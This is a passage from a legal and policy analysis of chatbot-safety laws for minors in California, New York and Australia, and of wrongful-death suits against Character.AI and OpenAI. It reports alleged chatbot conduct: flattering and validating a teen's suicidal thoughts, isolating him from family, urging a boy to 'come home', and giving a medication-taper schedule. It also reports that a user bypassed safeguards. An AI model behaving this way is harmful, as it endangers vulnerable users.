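| California AB 1064 | Vetoed in October 2025 | The same | Probably the company: that its chatbot was not foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 | Adam Raine's death and the veto of AB 1064 | The state: a breach. A child: a breach and actual harm from it |
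| New York's 2025 law | In force since November 2025 | Reported deaths | The attorney general: a breach |
| New York's 2026 law | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | "Tragic incidents" and experience with social media | The attorney general: a banned feature |
| Federal Trade Commission orders | Information-gathering only | Reports of harm to children | Nobody; companies must supply information |
| Federal GUARD Act | Apparently not enacted | Parents' testimony to the Senate | For its crimes, prosecutors: that a company knew of or recklessly ignored a risk |
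| Australia's industry codes | In force since March 2026 | Reports from schools | The regulator: a breach |

### California's first law and the veto

SB 243 requires operators to give notice that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Operators must also have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring users in crisis to a hotline. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break.

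A user injured by a violation can sue and collect at least $1,000 per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Someone who bought a subscription because a missing notice let him believe the chatbot was a real woman could presumably win without evidence about mental health. A family that blames a suicide on a missing protocol has a harder case, because it must show that a referral would probably have made a difference.

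Starting in July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The bill originally required outside audits, but amendments replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to the California Legislature. An increase in referrals could mean more users in crisis, better detection or more false alarms, so the reports will have the same weakness as OpenAI's figures.

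AB 1064 went much further. According to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*, it would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. Because the bill worded this as an exception to a ban, a court might well have required the company to prove that its product qualified.

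Hardly any company could have proved it. A language model can produce almost any text, and rare failures become predictable when enough people use it. Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every 10 million conversations, and children have 2 million conversations with it a day. It would then encourage a child to self-harm about once every five days, and the company would know that in advance. A court could have read "foreseeably" more leniently, but a cautious company would probably not have relied on that.

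Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, writing that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He argued that teenagers must learn to use AI safely and promised to work on a replacement.

### Adam's Law

The replacement, SB 1119, names Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His mother, Maria, testified for the bill. According to the office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote it, the chatbot had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI had backed a ballot measure with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, but dropped that measure and eventually supported SB 1119. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026.

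The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces AB 1064's test with a requirement to take "reasonable measures" to prevent a list of behaviors, so a company that took sensible precautions is not automatically in breach if its chatbot still does one of them. The list includes encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering excessively and encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, children get no push notifications and can use the chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.

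The company must assess the risks to children before launching or substantially changing a chatbot, much as European and British law require of platforms. In a joint letter, trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had called defining harm one of the hardest tasks (CalChamber, 2026). The law covers foreseeable physical harm, including suicide, but it covers psychological harm only if it is severe and would affect "a reasonable child". That limit is odd if the children most at risk are already depressed or isolated.

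The research does not support the exact time limits, since nobody in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged even half an hour a day. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues better support the rule against flattery. The evidence on emotional features is mixed, because people who used the engaging voice became less dependent than people who typed, at least after adjusting for time spent.

Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law's text is weaker, because a company can instead give the child a direct connection to a crisis line when the threat is credible and imminent. Read literally, the law also removes SB 243's duties toward minors in January 2027, six months before the new duties start.

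The state can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, without proving that any child was harmed. A child who sues must prove actual harm from a violation, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. If a company fails to enforce the two-hour limit and a girl talks to its chatbot for four hours a day, she has to show that the extra time harmed her, and no study comes close to establishing whether it did.

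Large companies must also pay for independent audits, the first by 2029. The final law omits a provision in a June version of the bill that would have given qualified researchers access to anonymized audit data. That access would have been one of California's better chances to find out whether the rules work.

### New York, Washington and Australia

New York's 2025 law, which is simpler than California's, requires regular reminders that the companion is not human and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans a dozen kinds of "unsafe" features for minors, including flattery, encouragement to keep secrets, and claims to be a real person with feelings. Hochul's reason was that there had been "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking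 action'*). She also presented the law as building on the state's restrictions on addictive social media feeds (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $25,000. The attorney general has to prove that a chatbot had a banned feature, but not that the feature hurt anyone. Proving that the chatbot had the feature could still be difficult. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a chatbot tells a nervous boy that his essay is good, it may be hard to tell whether that is flattery or a fair assessment.

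If a company challenges these laws and a court treats a chatbot's replies as protected speech, the state would have to justify the laws. California's Senate analysis covers First Amendment questions only for the provisions on notices and advertising, which are the easiest to defend, and not for the restrictions on what a chatbot may say to a child.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer-protection law, has mostly sought information. On 11 September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children. Such orders do not allege wrongdoing or set rules, but they require companies to hand over information that outside researchers lack. If the commission publishes what it learns, that information could matter more than another small trial.

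Senators from both parties introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, after a hearing at which bereaved parents testified. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks, and make it a crime to offer minors a chatbot while knowing of, or recklessly ignoring, a risk that it will solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. The House passed a broader package on children's online safety in June 2026, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. A Senate committee has advanced four competing proposals, some of them on chatbots, and several senators call the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

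Australia left companion chatbots out of its social media age limit but covers them in codes that the eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025. Services must keep minors from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and must check users' ages where the risk is high enough. The commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, had cited schools' reports that 10- and 11-year-olds were spending hours a day with companions. To enforce the codes, her office has to show that a company broke them but doesn't have to prove that a child became ill.

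### Acting early and cutting off support

The precautionary argument is in some respects stronger for chatbots than for social media. A company can stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm without withdrawing it, so a narrow rule deprives users of very little even if the danger turns out to be rare. Waiting for research is also less attractive because chatbots change so quickly. MIT and OpenAI tested GPT-4o in their trial, and OpenAI has since replaced it. If a trial begins today, the chatbot it uses may be obsolete by the time researchers publish the results.

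This argument works well for suicide protocols but less well for limits on time, memory and warmth, because those limits could remove something useful. Ambrose (2026) warns in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that many state bills copy ineffective social media rules and risk cutting children off from beneficial tools. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Companies make similar arguments, sometimes out of self-interest. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that companies have tried to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products.

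The objection deserves serious attention whoever makes it, because the people who lose most from a restriction may have the fewest alternatives. Texting a human peer relieved loneliness better than texting a chatbot, but a law that limits chatbots does not give a lonely person someone to text. A cautious company might respond to California's rule on emotional reliance by making its chatbot change the subject whenever a child is sad.

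A company might also shut children out, which SB 1119 allows. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from its chatbots, after several families had sued. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to avoid a ban, but the cost of complying with its replacement could lead other companies to ban children themselves. *Disrupted Companionship* suggests that the effects of losing a companion may vary with the circumstances and how the service handles the change. Surveys of Character.AI's teenage users before and after they lost access would be some of the best evidence on whether isolated teenagers turned to friends, another chatbot or nobody.

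## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

New York's attorney general can penalize a company for a banned chatbot feature without showing that the feature hurt anyone, but parents who sue over a child's death have to show that the chatbot helped cause it. They usually start with a word-for-word record of what the chatbot told the user, which K.G.M. lacked.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

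Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and mostly chatted with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, quit the basketball team, and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he could "come home" right away. The chatbot urged him to, and he died by suicide soon afterward.

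Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), she let most of the claims proceed, including those against Google. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

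Strict product liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover without proving that its maker was careless. The companies argued that it did not apply to Character.AI because the app was a service. Conway treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia was suing over its design, such as missing age checks, no way to exclude indecent content, and characters with human mannerisms, but not to the extent that she was suing over the ideas the characters expressed.

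Conway wrote only briefly about causation, saying that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That was enough to let the case proceed but would be too loose for a trial. One alleged defect was the missing age check, but Character.AI was rated 12 and over until August 2024, so a check that enforced the rating would have let in Garcia's 14-year-old son. Garcia would have had to prove that a safe app would have kept him out, or that a particular feature, such as the chatbots' human mannerisms, made him worse.

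The defendants also argued that Garcia could not blame the lack of a warning unless she habitually read warnings or monitored her son's devices. Conway knew of no legal authority requiring her to allege either habit. Garcia had said she would have stopped Sewell from using the app if she had known of the dangers. K.G.M.'s mother later gave similar testimony about phones.

Sewell's therapist, who did not know he was using Character.AI, blamed social media. At a trial, the defendants could have used that opinion to argue that social media was the cause. It would have been weak evidence, because the therapist had no chance to consider Character.AI.

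Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury weighed their claims. The companies did not disclose the terms. Defense lawyers writing on Mondaq point out that Garcia's case ended before the court reached the merits.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, a few months after the death of their son Adam. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence.

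The Raines argue that ChatGPT harmed their son Adam by agreeing with him too much. They say it was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his most self-destructive thoughts, according to Courthouse News. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege it systematically isolated him from his loved ones when he told it about his struggles. Blaming the design rather than a malfunction helps them show a defect, but it also lets OpenAI point out that many millions of people used the same design without harm. The Raines therefore have to explain why Adam was more vulnerable.

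OpenAI answered in November 2025 that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said Adam had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he started using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports that the company also said he was taking a medication that could worsen suicidal thoughts. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, so outsiders cannot check either side's reading.

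The published counts don't show how often ChatGPT encouraged suicide. It mentioned suicide 1,275 times, but some of those mentions may have been in replies that urged a call to a crisis line. If 100 such referrals each contained one mention, they would account for about 8 percent of the total. Someone would have to read the other mentions to tell how many encouraged suicide.

OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). Those flags, like the referrals, suggest that the company's software had detected the danger while the conversations continued. OpenAI cites the referrals as evidence that it tried to help, but the Raines can use them to argue that it had reason to do more.

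Earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim on their own, just as K.G.M.'s earlier troubles did not defeat hers. They also do not make death inevitable, since about nine in ten people who survive a suicide attempt do not later die by suicide. But a high survival rate does not show that the chatbot probably caused Adam's death. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 teenagers with a history like his would die within a year without a chatbot, and 15 would die with one that validated their thoughts. Nearly all of them would live either way, but the standard formula would attribute only 5 of the 15 deaths to the chatbot, a one in three chance that it caused any particular death. Nobody knows the real figures, so the Raines have to rely on evidence specific to Adam.

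OpenAI's weakest defense is probably misuse. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* reports that the company cited terms of use that require a parent's consent for minors and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse defeats a product claim only if the company proves that it was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. It is not extraordinary for a teenager to ignore terms of use. The defense is stronger for bypassing safeguards, unless that was easy to do. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

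### The litigation in December 2026

Raine is now part of a larger proceeding. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and stayed them until the court assigned a trial judge (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December, the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

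Tech Justice Law Project's *Seven “AI Delusional Disorder” Cases* (2025) describes living clients who say that ChatGPT induced delusions that led to involuntary commitment, debt or damaged reputations. No chatbot injury case appears to have reached a jury verdict yet. Any experts the California plaintiffs offer will have to meet the same Sargon standard under which Kuhl admitted most of K.G.M.'s experts.

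A central dispute in San Francisco is whether ChatGPT is a product. The San Francisco Focal reports that OpenAI argues it is a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically seen software that way. The answer affects the burden of proof. Under Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978), if a California plaintiff proves that a product's design caused an injury, the company can be required to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence claim, such as the one K.G.M. won, the plaintiff has to prove that the company was careless. Families have to prove causation in both kinds of claim, so winning this dispute would not make up for weak evidence of causation.

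States are suing too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, after its attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of the company (Faegre Drinker, *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), these suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims of safety, and secondarily of collecting children's data without proper consent.

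The eight states cite suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice, but mostly as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were false. They may be able to win on deception, as New Mexico did against Meta, without proving that ChatGPT caused any one death. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent. If OpenAI disputes that dependence harms people, the research on chatbots will matter more to the dependence claim than to the deception claim.

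### Suicide and crime as intervening causes

A family can prove that a chatbot contributed to a death and still lose. A court may find that a person's later act was a superseding cause, which frees the earlier wrongdoer from liability even if the harm would not have happened without the original wrong. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because they regarded it as a free and deliberate choice.

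There are several exceptions. A jail or psychiatric hospital that has custody of a person can have a duty to prevent a foreseeable suicide. In Tate v. Canonica (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress is liable if the distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. If the defendant was only negligent, the family must show that the negligence produced an impulse the person could not control. Many courts also do not treat an act as superseding if the risk of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock after three burglaries can still be liable for a fourth.

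OpenAI can cite Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988). A young man died by suicide after counseling from his pastors, and his parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that the pastors had no such duty, because they were not therapists and did not have custody of him. ChatGPT is not a therapist either, but the parents in Nally mainly complained that the pastors had failed to prevent the death, while the Raines say ChatGPT encouraged it. California's SB 243 also now requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for suicidal users, which makes it harder for them to argue that a suicide was unforeseeable.

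In Garcia, Conway considered the suicide in deciding whether the companies had a duty to Sewell, not whether his act broke the causal chain. She rejected Garcia's theory that control over the app was like custody of the boy. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and is in a position to control it, and Conway held that Garcia had alleged the companies did both. If a jury had heard the case, the companies could still have argued that Sewell's act was a superseding cause.

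Under Tate's test, the transcripts in a negligence case would be important but ambiguous, because months of conversation about suicide could be evidence of a considered decision or of a worsening illness. The Raines need to show a worsening illness or rely on one of the other exceptions. They would not have to show an uncontrollable impulse if they can prove that OpenAI intended to cause distress, but a company that released a chatbot too early did not necessarily intend that.

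When a user harms someone else, the link between the chatbot and the injury is less direct. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

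OpenAI cannot argue that her husband misused ChatGPT, accepted its terms of use or was already ill, so in those respects her case is easier than the Raines'. But she has to connect the company to a crime that another man chose to commit. If ChatGPT only gave him facts he could have found elsewhere in minutes, it may not have made any difference. If it encouraged him, or if he told it enough to reveal his plan, her case is much stronger. OpenAI's claim that it could not have known about the plan therefore depends heavily on what he typed.

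A similar question arises in the suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. The suit by the mother's estate was the first to link a chatbot to a homicide, according to Fortune (2025). In a related federal case, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to wait for the state courts but did not decide what caused the deaths. He refused partly because the claims over violence and suicide differed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

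### A death after medical advice

Claims over medical advice avoid many of these problems. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that controlled her seizures. They argue that the chatbot was in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

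General causation is hardly in dispute here, because doctors know that stopping such a drug can cause fatal seizures. The woman was apparently trying to manage her treatment, not to die, so the old rule about suicide doesn't apply. It is also highly foreseeable that a person will follow advice they are given. The parents mainly have to show that she relied on the schedule and would not have tapered off the drug in the same way without it. If her pharmacy records and remaining pills match the schedule in the chat, the parents may be able to show this without psychiatric testimony.

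A Florida pastor's claim falls in between. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he says ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Doctors can estimate what earlier treatment would have achieved, but they can't tell whether he would have gone to the hospital sooner if he had never asked ChatGPT.

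### What AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. So OpenAI cannot argue that ChatGPT is to blame for a particular sentence because the company never told it to write that sentence.

Without AB 316, a company could have argued that its chatbot was like an independent third person whose act broke the chain of causation. That argument would have been weak anyway, because a chatbot is not a legal person and the company chose to release it. The law mainly spares plaintiffs from having to rebut it.

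The law leaves other defenses intact. Even if a company admits that its chatbot gave a dreadful answer, it can present evidence on causation and foreseeability, such as evidence that the user would have died anyway or that nobody could have foreseen what he did. It can also argue that someone else was partly at fault. OpenAI's arguments in Raine are similar, so AB 316 would do little to help Adam's parents. Adam also died before the law took effect, and courts usually presume that new statutes do not apply to earlier events.

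### How far a transcript goes

Social media plaintiffs have to separate a platform's design from the posts that other users wrote. A chatbot plaintiff can cite a sentence that the defendant's own product generated, with the exact time and everything the user wrote before and after it. A transcript can establish that the exposure came before the harm, which surveys often can't do, and it may also record the user's reasons. If a boy wrote that he had planned to tell his mother but changed his mind because of the chatbot's last reply, that would be better evidence of specific causation than anything K.G.M.'s jurors heard.

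Plaintiffs can also force companies to hand over chat logs. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's chats to the woman who says he is a danger to her, as Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.

These cases have less research behind them than the social media cases. K.G.M.'s experts could draw on dozens of experiments, while the four-week trial of 981 ChatGPT users did not test whether chatbots cause suicide. This matters less when the harm is suicide, because jurors need little science to accept that words can push a vulnerable person toward it. A Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 for pressing her boyfriend to kill himself, mostly in texts and calls, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction. Prosecutors had to prove causation beyond a reasonable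 doubt, a far higher standard than the Raines face.

Psychosis claims are different because jurors cannot judge from everyday experience whether a chatbot can cause psychosis, and psychiatrists' case reports do not settle the question. Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, two of the plaintiffs who sued in October, say that months of conversations with ChatGPT made them psychotic, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). A transcript full of delusions may mean that the chatbot caused them or that the user already had them. The early messages matter most because they may show whether the user or the chatbot introduced the idea.

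Tech Justice Law says that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, had no history of mental illness, that the police found no family or emotional cause, and that ChatGPT drew him unprompted into conversations about life as suffering. If the logs support that last claim, OpenAI cannot easily argue that he raised the subject himself, which is part of what makes his case stronger than some others. The lack of a history of mental illness is weaker evidence, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in a study of 27 states that about half the people who died by suicide had no known mental health condition.

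A transcript cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. OpenAI could run the same conversation through a different version of its model a thousand times and count how often the reply was safer, but no such test can show how the person would have responded to a safer reply.

The cases that reach court are also a selected sample, because lawyers start with a death and then look for chatbot conversations. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with ChatGPT. Suppose that one in 20,000 of them dies in the following week whatever ChatGPT does, and that it gave 1 percent of them a terrible answer. About 31 families a year (1,200,000 ÷ 20,000 × 0.01 × 52) would then have a damning transcript although ChatGPT had caused none of the deaths. The transcripts would still prove that the answers were terrible, and jurors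 would find it hard not to treat that as proof that ChatGPT caused the deaths.

### Section 230 and free speech

OpenAI also argues that Section 230 blocks the Raines' claims. The statute covers only information supplied by *another* "information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible even in part for creating or developing the information. The families respond that ChatGPT's sentences did not exist until OpenAI's model produced them.

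A defender of immunity can reply that a language model recombines text other people wrote, in response to a prompt the user wrote. This is plausible when a chatbot quotes a web page, but much less so when it composes a new message to a troubled teenager. Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said they do not think it covers generative AI. Character.AI has a slightly better argument than OpenAI because its users can write their own characters, although Garcia alleged that even those characters relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway's ruling did not address Section 230.

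The families' best argument against Section 230 is that the chatbot's words belong to OpenAI and not to other people. But that argument also makes it easier for OpenAI to claim that the words are its own speech and that the First Amendment protects them.

In a Garcia motion that AEI quotes, Character Technologies argued that courts have "consistently" dismissed claims over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. It also relied on its users' right to receive speech. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that a language model's output is speech. The companies had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a model express anything. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion in Moody v. NetChoice that the First Amendment may apply differently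 when people leave a decision to an AI.

Free speech advocates disliked this part of the ruling. FIRE, a free speech group, calls the analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says in its title that the ruling "misses the mark". They have a good point about where the ruling could lead, because if chatbot output were not speech at all, a state could forbid chatbots to criticize the governor. A person who asks a chatbot about politics has an interest in the answer even if no human wrote it.

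But speech can still lead to liability. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a roving disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, although it had only broadcast the contest and the teenagers had chosen to speed. By contrast, in McCollum v. CBS (1988), a California appeals court dismissed a suit by parents who blamed Ozzy Osbourne's songs for their son's suicide. One reason was that Osbourne had not interacted with any particular listener or urged him on in real time.

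A chatbot replies to one person, often after that person has disclosed being in danger, so the exchange resembles the radio contest more than the record. The widow in the Florida State case is also arguing that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The companies' position is stronger when a chatbot discusses a painful subject in general terms. This is a problem for Mathias Habib's father, because part of his complaint concerns Stoic philosophy. A court that held a company liable for that alone would have trouble explaining why a library should not be liable too.

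Eric Goldman, the law professor who criticized the K.G.M. trial, warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may give plaintiffs "false hope". He is right that surviving a motion to dismiss proves little. The settlement then ended the chance of an appeal ruling that might have guided other courts on whether a chatbot's words are speech.
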